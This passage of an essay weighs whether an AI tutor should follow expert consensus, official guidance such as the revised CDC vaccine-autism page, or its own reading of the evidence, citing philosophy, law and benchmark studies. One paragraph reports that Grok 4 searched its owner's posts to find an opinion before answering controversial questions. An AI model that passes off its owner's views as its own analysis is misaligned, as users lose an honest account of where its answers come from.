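The Trust accepted the criticism and the BBC trained its staff, but the habit persisted. In August 2017 Radio 4's *Today* programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and a prominent critic of climate policy, who said that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the past decade. They had risen, but the presenter did not challenge him. The BBC later upheld complaints about the interview. Evidently, a written rule doesn't guarantee due weight, even among professional journalists who know it well.

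Neither organisation measures weight by counting words, and a tutor shouldn't either. If it did, a position with 3% support would get three words of a 100-word answer. An unfamiliar minority view may also take longer to explain than a majority view that the student already half knows. The easiest solution is to state the split, as in "about a third of economists disagree", and then explain each position at whatever length it needs. Stating the split also guards against the false balance that experimenters have found when people read two sides at similar length.

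### Why the number of experts matters

Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) is about a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use: how well each expert argues, whether other experts agree with them, what qualifications they have, what interests or biases might influence them, and how often they have been right before.

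A layperson usually can't check the premises of experts' arguments. Goldman thinks she can still learn something from how a debate goes, for example if one expert answers every objection and the other keeps dodging. But a practised speaker can look good without being right. Track records are better evidence where a layperson can check them. Anyone can go outside to see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted, but few predictions in economics or nutrition are as easy to check.

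Of Goldman's five, agreement among other experts is the kind of evidence that a tutor can supply most easily in one sentence. It can also be extremely strong. Suppose that ten experts answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, and they make their mistakes independently. Nine say yes and one says no. If the true answer is yes, the probability that these nine are right and the tenth is wrong is 0.7⁹ × 0.3. If the true answer is no, the probability of the same votes is 0.3⁹ × 0.7. The ratio of the two is

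(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁹⁻¹ = (7/3)⁸ ≈ 880.

A student who began with no idea either way should now think that yes is about 880 times as likely as no. No single expert in this example is especially reliable, and nearly all of the strength of the evidence comes from the experts' independence.

If the nine all studied under one teacher and repeat whatever he thinks, they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their nine votes count as one. With one vote on each side, the odds are (7/3)⁰, or 1 to 1, and the student has learned nothing. If the nine came from three schools of three, each following its own teacher, the odds would be (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. Goldman likewise argues that followers who believe everything their guru tells them add nothing to his opinion, however many there are.

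Most researchers are somewhere in between. They think for themselves, but they read the same journals and analyse the same data. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the evidence they share is misleading enough to make each of them right only 30% of the time. The odds after a nine-to-one vote then drop from 880 to 1 to just under 19 to 1. Adding more experts can't raise them above 19 to 1, because the remaining doubt is about the shared evidence.

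A tutor should therefore report the votes and not convert them into a probability that the majority is right. If experts were fully independent and each had a 70% chance of being right, only the margin would matter, and a vote of 55 to 45 would give the majority odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. But people rightly don't treat such a split among economists as close to proof.

Monte Verde shows that agreement among experts can depend heavily on shared evidence. Most of the archaeologists who accepted the older date had not worked at the site and relied on the excavators and the group that visited in 1997. Whether or not the 2026 challenge succeeds, their agreement was weaker evidence for the date than their number would suggest.

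### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Boaz Miller notes in a 2013 paper that researchers may agree because they have found the truth, but also because they share an interest or a prejudice, or by luck. He argues that knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus when three conditions hold. The researchers must mean the same thing by their terms and share basic standards of evidence, so that the agreement is real. Several different lines of evidence must appear to support the conclusion. And the people who agree must be socially diverse, because otherwise a shared bias could explain their agreement.

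The Dunning School's consensus fails the diversity condition badly because nearly all the historians who shared it were white. Economists' agreement about the minimum wage in the 1960s does poorly on the evidence condition because it relied mostly on one model and one type of data. A careful observer could have noticed both weaknesses before opinion shifted. By contrast, the conclusion that human activity is warming the planet draws on thermometers, satellites, ice cores and basic physics, and researchers in countries with opposed interests accept it.

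A tutor could therefore briefly say what a consensus is based on. "Most archaeologists accept this date, mainly because of one excavation" is only a little longer than "most archaeologists accept this date", and much more informative.

Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, sets two conditions in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) for judging a scientific claim safe from reversal. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to state the claim as a fact, without hedging, and the scientific community must be large, international and diverse. He argues that no claim that met both has ever been overturned. One possible exception is the ether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Vickers can reply that physics was then a small profession concentrated in a few countries. But nobody polled those physicists, so his historical claim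 is hard to test, and there is some risk of deciding after the fact that a failed consensus never met the conditions.

Even so, his threshold is useful to a tutor. When agreement is above 95%, the tutor can state the claim without qualification, because adding "some scientists disagree" would mislead. Few open questions about diet, wages or the first Americans come near that level, so the tutor should describe the split on most of them.

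### Acceptance and evidence can diverge

OpenAI's phrase joins "acceptance" with "evidential support", but the two can conflict, and the company doesn't say which should take priority. They conflicted over the minimum wage in the mid-1990s. Card and Krueger's New Jersey study had found no job losses, but most economists still expected them. Even in 2000, 73.5% of the American Economic Association members surveyed agreed, some of them conditionally, that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. A tutor that went by acceptance would have presented job losses first, while one persuaded by the New Jersey study would have started with its finding that there were none.

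Supporters of expert weighting reply that when experts accept a position, they are mostly judging the evidence, and they are the people best able to judge it. Experts may have good reasons for not changing their minds after a new study, and in this case Neumark and William Wascher were already disputing the methods. The tutor can also report both the experts' view and the new finding. In 1995, it could have told a student that most economists expected job losses but that a prominent new study had found none.

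The reply works, but it doesn't settle which fact should come first. Wikipedia puts acceptance first, and anyone who holds this view consistently has to do the same, because a tutor that overrules the experts based on its own reading of the studies is no longer weighting positions as they do. A tutor that follows the experts will therefore sometimes give more room to the weaker case.

### Joint statements can hide dissent

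In "Masking Disagreement among Experts" (2006), the philosopher of biology John Beatty showed that experts who issue a joint statement may not all believe it, though readers tend to assume they do. He studied the geneticists whom the US National Academy of Sciences brought together in the 1950s to assess the dangers of atomic radiation. They disagreed seriously about how much genetic damage the radiation would do, but they produced a report that they could all accept, partly because open disagreement might have weakened their authority with the public. Each agreed to let the report stand as the group's position without necessarily believing everything in it.

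Joint reports can also leave out the part that experts can't agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets because too little research had been published on them. The report acknowledged the exclusion, but the range was easier to quote without that caveat. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the search for consensus had led the panel to understate such uncertainties. If a tutor gave a student only the range, the student wouldn't learn that the experts' agreement covered only part of the problem.

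The remedy is to use individual experts' answers where they exist. A survey records each economist's view separately, so disagreement can't get lost in a committee's drafting. The Chicago panel also publishes its members' comments, so readers can see why someone voted "uncertain". But archaeologists and historians have no regular poll, so a tutor has to estimate the split from reviews and published replies. It should tell the student that it is estimating. Beatty's objection is therefore stronger in history than in economics.

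### Current opinion can be out of date

A tutor that follows the experts will be wrong whenever they are, and it will correct itself only after they do. In 1990 it would have told students that the Clovis people were probably the first in the Americas. The lag gets longer if the tutor depends on surveys, which are infrequent. Just before the results of the 2000 survey of economists came out, a tutor using the 1990 survey would have overstated outright agreement with the minimum wage statement by about 17 percentage points.

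A defender can answer that nobody knows in advance which challenges will succeed. If researchers could tell where the evidence would lead, most would already have changed their views. A tutor that switched to the younger date for Monte Verde in March 2026 would have been teaching a claim that several specialists rejected within months. Proportional weighting also lets a student hear about a minority view before it prevails. In 1990, more than a third of the economists surveyed disagreed with the statement or accepted it only with a condition, and a tutor that followed the rule would have told the student so.

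This is a good defence against the charge that the rule suppresses new ideas. It is weaker against the charge of slowness, because researchers do not always change their views as soon as the evidence changes. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported in 2019 that when a leading life scientist died young, outsiders began to publish more in that scientist's field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Apparently the scientist's prominence had held back some good work. The tutor can partly compensate for this slowness by reporting how expert opinion has changed over time. "Agreement has fallen by half since 1990" is as much a fact about expert opinion as the latest percentage, and it helps the student see that the figure may change again.

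### The answer on the minimum wage

Asked whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs, a tutor that followed this view might reply:

> Economists are divided on whether a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. In a large survey of American economists in 2020–21, about 30% agreed that it does, 35% agreed with conditions, and 35% disagreed. Outright agreement has halved since 1990. Those who expect job losses argue that employers hire fewer people when labour costs more. Those who doubt it point out that jobs hardly fell in many places after modest increases, and argue that some employers have enough power over wages to pay more without cutting staff. More economists worry about large increases than small ones. Whether the minimum should go up also depends on how you weigh the workers who gain against any who lose their jobs.

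If the student asks which side is right, the tutor doesn't choose one. It can explain that no answer has close to 95% support, and that most published estimates for past American increases show job losses that are small compared with the gain in pay. It can also tell her what the two sides are arguing about now, such as whether to measure employment as a share of each state's population. If she asks whether Congress should raise the minimum wage, it can give her the economists' votes on the factual part and the main arguments about fairness, and leave the decision to her.

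## The view that a tutor should follow the syllabus and official guidance

On this view, a tutor should teach the student's syllabus and, on health and other public matters, what the responsible public body advises. If researchers change their minds, the tutor waits until the exam board or the government changes the course.

People who hold this view mainly care about who has the right to decide what children learn. Parents can complain to a school, and voters can remove a government whose curriculum they dislike. Neither has similar power over a technology company, which can change what its tutor tells millions of students in a single update. The philosopher Amy Gutmann made the underlying argument in *Democratic Education* (1987), that citizens should use democratic institutions to settle their disagreements about what children should learn, rather than leave the decision to parents alone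 or to a wise few. But she also argued that a government may not use schools to stop children from considering rival ideas.

There are also practical arguments for following the syllabus. A syllabus is deliberately simplified, and a student who hears about every dispute over the supply-and-demand model before she can draw it may learn neither the model nor the disputes. She also needs good marks, since her grade may decide which university accepts her, and examiners have to follow the mark scheme.

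### Balance in English schools

Section 406 of the Education Act 1996 bans the promotion of partisan political views in teaching. Section 407 requires heads, governors and local authorities to take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views on political issues. These sections cover schools that local authorities maintain, and other rules put the same duties on academies and private schools.

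The Department for Education explains the duties in *Political impartiality in schools* (2022), last updated in March 2025. A balanced presentation need not give each view equal time, and teachers need not offer balance where there is a factual consensus. They can explain the evidence for climate change without adding unsupported claims that humans are not causing it. What to do about climate change may be a political issue, in which case teachers should present opposing views without promoting any of them.

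A court had already made a similar distinction in 2007, when a parent, Stewart Dimmock, challenged the government's decision to send Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* to secondary schools. The government accepted that the film presented political views, according to the New Law Journal, so the argument was about what "partisan" meant and what the duty of balance required. Mr Justice Burton compared the film's scientific claims with the IPCC's reports and listed nine that departed from them. Schools could still show the film, with notes for teachers that pointed out the problems. Although he was applying a law about political balance, he judged the film's factual claims against scientific consensus. On factual questions, a tutor that followed English law would therefore mostly report what researchers think.

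The guidance also covers arguments that mix fact and policy. Before an election, teachers can examine how well economic theory and academic studies support each party's claims, as long as they don't lead pupils to a single conclusion. A tutor could discuss the employment effects of a minimum wage in the same way.

It is less clear how a school could supervise the tutor. The duties don't apply directly to outside organisations, but *Political impartiality in schools* makes schools responsible for what those organisations tell pupils. It advises teachers to check resources before using them and to stay in the room with visiting speakers. Nobody can check a chatbot's answers in advance, because it writes new ones for each pupil. Supporters of this view can fairly reply that a tutor is at least easier to predict if it keeps to the syllabus.

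The guidance has limits as a rule for tutors. It is non-statutory. Schools Week's *Political impartiality guidance* quotes a warning that the guidance could make schools less likely to tackle political issues at all. It also doesn't cover further education colleges, where many English students take their A-levels.

### What examiners reward

Cambridge International's IGCSE Economics, a course for students of about 14 to 16, includes the minimum wage among the government policies that affect pay. Students analyse it mainly with supply and demand. The syllabus leaves out the model of an employer with the power to set wages, which is central to the research of the past thirty years. It describes a competitive market correctly but lags behind research on how well real labour markets fit that description.

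AQA, an English exam board, includes the employer-power model in its A-level economics specification, which schools began teaching in 2015. Students must also know the advantages and disadvantages of a national minimum wage. All A-level economics exams award some marks for evaluation, so a student can gain marks by explaining why job losses might be small. She still risks losing marks if a question asks her to draw the effect of a minimum wage above the market rate, but the risk is much smaller in an essay on whether the government should raise the minimum wage.

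Some exam questions are about the guidance itself. Students of AQA's GCSE in food preparation and nutrition learn the Eatwell Guide, the British government's picture of a balanced diet. If the examiner asks what the guide recommends, the correct answer is the guide's, whatever nutrition researchers think of its advice.

To follow the syllabus, a tutor has to know which one the student is taking. A model may mix up two exam boards or use a mark scheme that the board has since replaced, so it should ask the student and work from the current document where it can.

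### The 2025–2030 US dietary guidelines

The US government revises its dietary guidelines every five years. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, federal agencies base their nutrition teaching materials on these guidelines, so the guidelines reach many students. Normally a committee of outside scientists reviews the research, and two government departments then write the guidelines from its report.

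The Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee (2024) submitted its report in December 2024. The Trump administration, which took office the next month, set the report aside, commissioned its own review, and published the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* in January 2026.

| | The committee's advice | The guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated fat | Less than 10% of calories, with unsaturated fat in its place | In general no more than 10% of calories, with more research needed on which fats are best |
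| Cooking fat | Vegetable oils instead of butter | Oils such as olive oil first, with butter or beef tallow as other options |
| Dairy | Low-fat or fat-free from the age of two | Full-fat |
| Protein | More beans, peas and lentils, less red and processed meat | A variety of animal and plant foods, including red meat |

The government gave its reasons in *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*. It mainly objected that the committee had viewed every scientific question through the lens of health equity, which the government thought belonged in policy, not in the assessment of evidence. Of the 56 committee recommendations it listed, it adopted 14, partly adopted 12 and rejected 30. Many of the rejected ones concern research plans or presentation, such as what to call a food group, so these numbers exaggerate the scientific disagreement.

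The two sides also disagree about how the replacement review was done. The government says it used fixed protocols and two independent reviewers for each part. In *I served on the expert committee that advised the government*, a member of the original committee objects that there was no publicly available protocol, that the wider field had no say in choosing the topics, and that the extent of peer review was unclear.

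According to the National Law Review, the government's review found no clear heart benefit from cutting saturated fat below what Americans now eat on average. That finding is close to a live controversy, since researchers disagree about how much people at low risk gain from eating less saturated fat. The advice on butter is harder to defend, because trials favour replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. The American College of Cardiology's *How Do the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines For Americans Measure Up* (2026) finds both some evidence-based advances in the guidelines and departures from the committee's advice. The guidelines moved away from mainstream advice on fat without adopting a fringe view.

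They are also hard to follow as written. On a 2,000-calorie diet, the 10% limit allows about 22 grams of saturated fat. Three cups of whole milk contain roughly 14 grams and a tablespoon of butter about 7, which leaves almost nothing for meat, eggs or cheese. *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*, from The Nutrition Source at Harvard's school of public health, notes the same tension between the limit and the new food pyramid, which includes steak, butter and full-fat milk.

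If an American student asks whether the government recommends full-fat dairy, a tutor should say yes. But the guidelines alone are a poor answer if she asks whether full-fat milk is better for her heart, so the tutor should add that the scientific committee recommended low-fat dairy and that the government rejected its advice.

### Vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, said on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On its revised *Autism and Vaccines* page, the CDC calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. KFF Health News reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the *New York Times* he had ordered the change himself.

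The next day, more than 40 organisations, including the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Medical Association, rejected the new wording in the AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025). CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reports that researchers in seven countries have carried out 40 high-quality studies of 5.6 million people since 1998. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics called the studies' conclusion "clear and unambiguous". Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer that August, said the agency's scientists took no part in the decision.

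The new wording sets a standard that no research could meet, because a study can show only that a risk is smaller than some amount, not that it is exactly zero. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues followed more than 650,000 Danish children and found that those who had the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were 7% less likely to receive an autism diagnosis. The margin of error ran from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. The study didn't rule out a 2% increase, but it found no evidence of one.

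The page does identify a real gap in the research. In 2012 the US Institute of Medicine judged the evidence on autism and the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine inadequate to accept or reject a link, because the only relevant study it had found had no unvaccinated comparison group. A tutor can tell a student that researchers have studied some vaccines much more than others, but a shortage of studies on one vaccine isn't evidence that it causes autism.

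Later events have not strengthened the case for the new wording. In July 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote had been critical to Kennedy's confirmation, agreed to support a nominee for CDC director after the agency edited the page. The edited page still described the original claim as not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*). In August President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines, although Kennedy's research had produced no evidence of a link to autism (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*).

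Supporters of this view can answer that voters will judge the administration, and that a tutor that overrules a bad agency could later overrule a good one. But an election that decides who runs the CDC can't make a claim about autism true. Following official guidance also doesn't give a single answer here, because official bodies disagree. In December 2025 the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism. A tutor that presented the CDC's position as the scientific view would mislead a student on a question that may affect her health.

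Nobody seems to have published a comparison of chatbots' answers before and after the CDC page changed. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of public conversations with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, includes an exchange that shows how the change could matter. A user asked about thimerosal, a preservative in some vaccines, and Grok described its side effects as usually mild, "per CDC data". When the user asked whether the CDC was reliable, Grok replied that it had a strong record but was not flawless. One exchange can't establish how chatbots usually behave, but if training on decades of older CDC pages has led a model to treat the agency as reliable, the model could retrieve the new page and repeat it with the same confidence. It might also pick up the wrong part of the page, which keeps its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk, above text that argues against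 it.

### A banned passage in a Japanese textbook

Japan's education ministry screens school textbooks before publication and can demand changes. In the early 1980s the historian Saburō Ienaga wanted his high school textbook to mention Unit 731, the army unit that killed prisoners in medical experiments in occupied China. The ministry told him to delete the passage, arguing that there was not yet enough credible research on the subject.

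Ienaga sued in 1984. In 1997 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the screening system but ruled this demand unlawful because scholars had already established the main facts when the ministry made it. Official accountability did work, but it took thirteen years, and by then the pupils who should have read the passage had left school. A tutor that followed the approved textbook would also have left the passage out. That omission would break Gutmann's own limit, so someone who accepts her argument for democratic control has a reason to let the tutor answer a pupil who asks what the army did.

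### Adding a sentence to the exam answer

One compromise is to give the expected exam answer and add a sentence on how researchers now see the question. This works when the exam answer is true under a condition that the tutor can state in that sentence. For example, a minimum wage above the market rate reduces employment if employers compete for workers and have to pay the going rate. A student who is told this can draw the diagram the exam expects and know what it assumes.

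When researchers have replaced a view, the tutor should put the correction first. Suppose an old mark scheme still credits "the Clovis people were the first Americans". The tutor can tell the student that most archaeologists have abandoned this view, and then that her examiner may still expect it. If it gave the exam answer and added only that "research has moved on", she could reasonably think the answer needed just a small update.

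One sentence is also not enough when she might act on the answer. "The CDC does not accept that vaccines are unrelated to autism, though many doctors disagree" describes both positions accurately, but it makes a fringe view sound like one side of an evenly split medical debate. In this case, the tutor should begin with the research and explain that the CDC page departs from it.

A student who is revising may forget even a good sentence about the research, since she will concentrate on whatever earns marks. The tutor can help by showing her where using the research would earn marks.

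For a student whose course covers only supply and demand, the answer might be:

> For your exam, you can draw the supply and demand for labour, with the minimum wage above the point where they cross. At that wage, employers want fewer workers and more people want jobs, and the gap between the two is unemployment. Employment falls further if employers' demand for labour is elastic. The diagram assumes that employers compete for workers and can't set wages. Economists disagree about how well that fits real low-paid jobs, and most estimates of job losses from past American increases are small. If a question asks you to discuss or evaluate the policy, you can add this after explaining the diagram.

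## The view that a tutor should judge the evidence itself

A tutor could also read the studies on a question and tell the student what it concludes from them, even when most experts or a government agency think otherwise. In 1995, for example, a tutor persuaded by Card and Krueger's New Jersey study would have told students that a modest minimum wage increase probably eliminates few jobs, even if most economists disagreed.

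Supporters argue that expert opinion is only a summary of the evidence and often lags behind it. Most white historians, for instance, took half a century to accept Du Bois's criticism of the Dunning School. This example supports the argument less than it seems to, because a model trained on the histories of the day would probably have absorbed those historians' assumptions.

Experts can also face pressure over their conclusions. David Card told an interviewer in 2006 that he had lost friends over his minimum wage research and that some economists saw it as a betrayal of their discipline. In 1948 the Soviet state made Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics official doctrine, and biologists who objected lost their jobs. A tutor that relied on Soviet biologists' stated opinions in 1950 would have taught students to reject genetics. An AI model has no friends or job to lose, though the company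 that runs it has its own interests.

A model can also read far more than a person can. A systematic review takes a team 67 weeks on average. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an AI system that takes a research question, finds and screens studies, extracts and pools their results, and rates each study's risk of bias. The system can also show how the pooled estimate changed as each study came out. A tutor with such a system could update its answer every week, whereas the American Economic Association's members have judged the minimum wage statement about once a decade.

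### What xAI says about Grok

xAI, the company behind Grok, comes closest to holding this view. Elon Musk, who founded it, said in April 2023 that he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. The company's stated mission in xAI's *Our Mission* is to "advance our collective understanding of the universe".

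Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, gave a fuller definition of truth seeking when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines it as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence, logic, data and reasoning from first principles. The definition leaves out expert opinion, but SpaceX also wants Grok to explain the world "as accurately as current knowledge allows", and on most questions that knowledge comes from experts.

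xAI's instructions to the model are more specific. In May 2025 the instructions for Grok's replies on X included the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", as the site techyes reports. A model can follow this and still agree with the experts nearly all the time.

Musk went further the next month, announcing that Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. This would make the model's mistakes harder to find. If Grok wrongly deleted a study as an error, the next version would be less likely to learn of it.

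Telling a model to think independently also does not ensure that it will. In July 2025 Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, reported that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that when users asked for the model's opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none and looked for xAI's or Musk's instead. The company then added the instruction "Responses must stem from your independent analysis".

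### The US rule on truth-seeking AI

President Trump made truth-seeking a condition of federal AI contracts in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Agencies may buy only language models whose developers followed two principles, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". The second requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

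The order applies only to federal purchases, so it doesn't cover a school district that buys a tutor. It doesn't specify who decides what is true. A tutor could acknowledge uncertainty, as the order requires, either by reporting how economists divide on the minimum wage or by giving its own estimate with a margin of error. The order also doesn't specify what a model should do when a federal agency disagrees with the research, as the CDC now does on vaccines and autism.

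The implementing guidance leaves these questions open too. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), who directs the White House budget office, told agencies to write the two principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Sellers must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, user guides and a way to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, including the instructions that govern how the model responds when reliable information is contradictory. The guidance sets no test of whether the model's answers are true. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

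Agencies have nevertheless begun to enforce the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff in May how to apply them. A draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, at first asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their AI complied. The June 2026 version drops the reference to efforts and requires them to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

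### Can models match a systematic review?

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) notes that leading models now score close to the maximum on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on PubMedQA, which asks about one research abstract at a time. A tutor that judges the evidence has a harder task because it must weigh several studies that may conflict.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called MedEvidence. It took 284 findings from 100 Cochrane reviews and turned each into a question about how an outcome differed between two treatments. One question compared a device that closes a hole in the heart with drug treatment for preventing strokes. The models received the studies that the reviewers had used, as full articles where these were free to reuse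 and as abstracts otherwise. They then chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a definite answer that looked plausible. A tutor with this habit would make many questions in this field sound more settled than they are.

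The models also had trouble when individual studies did not support the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study supported the answer on its own, but 41% of the time when none did. DeepSeek V3 itself had judged what each study supported, so the gap partly measures its own consistency.

A review can legitimately reach a conclusion that none of its studies supports alone. Suppose three trials each find that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 20%, with a margin of error from 40% lower to 7% higher. Each trial alone is inconclusive. Pooling them divides the standard error by √3, which narrows the margin to between 32% and 5% lower, and that is evidence of a benefit. A reader who counts three inconclusive trials and concludes that the drug makes no difference has made a basic mistake.

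Experts can also discount a study because its methods are weak. Polzak and colleagues told the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence, but the models still showed too little scepticism. Extra medical training didn't help either, and usually lowered their scores.

The benchmark gave the models only abstracts for about two-thirds of the articles, while the reviewers could read further. The answer key is the reviewers' conclusion, so the test counts every disagreement as the model's error and cannot show that a model judged the evidence better than the reviewers did. On the other hand, the reviews came out between 2014 and early 2024, so some models may have been trained on the conclusions, which would have made the test easier.

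These models are also old now. Nobody seems to have published results for the current ones on the same questions, and they would probably do better, but related tests from the past year or so have found similar faults:

- GPT-5 beat the much weaker GPT-4o-mini by only 2 to 6 percentage points on questions about systematic reviews in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025). It was right 59% of the time about the least cited reviews and 79% about the most cited. Apparently it had learned the famous findings better, so some of what looks like its judgement is memory.
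- Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, asked models to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, which are reviews that pool results statistically. Models did better with the studies in front of them than from memory. But when the researchers slipped in false evidence, every model built it into a coherent, false conclusion.
- *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) had ten models rate trials for bias. Even when a model gave the wrong rating, it had often found much of the relevant text and then reasoned badly from it.
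- *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.5, found that models give too much credit to several reports of the same trial, even when they recognise that the reports share a source. This is the mistake of counting nine followers of one teacher as nine independent experts.

*MetaSyn* (2026) compared AI systems' work, including their search for studies, with 422 published meta-analyses and judged the systems "far from perfect". A system like *AutoSynthesis* can therefore complete every step of a review and still produce a result that isn't good enough to weigh against the experts' conclusions.

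### Judging how much a result should count

Testing whether a model matches old reviews partly measures its agreement with experts. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking models against experimental results. Each of its 96,000 test cases states a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers compare that probability with the result of an experiment they withheld from the model.

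Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were fairly good at ranking hypotheses. They gave a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one about three times in four. But their probabilities were poor when measured by the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average of (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Half the hypotheses were true, and a forecaster that always answered 50% would score 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than that.

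The test may be partly at fault. Most guesses about a drug and a gene are wrong in real life, but half of those in the test were right, so a model that based its probabilities on the real-life rate would set them too low. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

The other main finding was that every model overreacted to new results. The same excuse doesn't cover this, because Igoe and colleagues measured overreaction in a way that doesn't depend on where a model starts. They calculated β, the number you would multiply a model's changes in log odds by to make them the right size on average. If β is 0.5, a model that quadruples the odds after a new experiment should only have doubled them. The values ranged from 0.13 for a small open model to 0.89 for a version the researchers had trained on the task, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol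 in between. A tutor that overreacted like this to the 2026 paper on Monte Verde would tell students that the site's old date had been overturned, then reverse itself when the replies came out.

Rewarding an open model for accurate probabilities did help. The best-scoring version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time. A model trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third stayed well calibrated but lost its ability to rank hypotheses. The training also required 32,000 cases with known answers in each area. No comparable set of cases exists for the effects of minimum wage increases or for questions in history.

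### Why success in mathematics doesn't settle it

AI models have recently proved major open conjectures in mathematics, including some that experts had failed to prove for decades. One could reasonably ask why such a model shouldn't also be trusted to overrule nutritionists.

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program can then check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. After that, it doesn't matter who or what found the proof, or how. The checker also makes training easier, because developers can reward a model only for proofs that pass.

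No program can check the claim that an egg a day is safe for most people. Software can confirm that a reviewer pooled the numbers correctly, but someone still has to decide whether the egg-eaters in a study also ate more bacon, and whether a five-week change in LDL predicts heart attacks decades later. Developers who want to train a model to make such decisions have to reward it for agreeing with existing reviews or with human raters, so its judgement is not fully independent of the experts it is supposed to check.

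A program is even less able to check the causes of a war. Historians agree that Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support in early July 1914. They disagree about how much Germany is to blame for the First World War. The answer depends partly on what would have happened without that promise, which no archive or future experiment can show.

### When the tutor and the experts disagree

A tutor's own judgement changes the lesson only when it differs from the experts' view, so its accuracy in those cases is what matters. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions of some kind the majority of experts is right 90% of the time and the tutor 80%, and that their errors are independent. The tutor alone is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of cases, and the experts alone in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. When they disagree, the tutor is right with probability

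0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%.

The tutor is right in most of its disagreements with experts only if it is more accurate than they are overall, whether or not its errors are independent of theirs. If the experts are right 99% of the time, as they may be on questions with near-total agreement, a tutor that is 80% accurate has only about a 4% chance of being right when it disagrees with them. If such a tutor disagreed with nearly all vaccine researchers, it should conclude that it had probably made a mistake.

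The student can't do this calculation because she doesn't know how accurate the tutor is. She also can't judge its accuracy by how well it argues. The models that Ha and colleagues tested wrote coherent conclusions from false evidence, and a novice would have had no reason to doubt those conclusions. A good track record would help, but developers would have to publish one for each subject, and it would take years to build where new studies resolve questions slowly.

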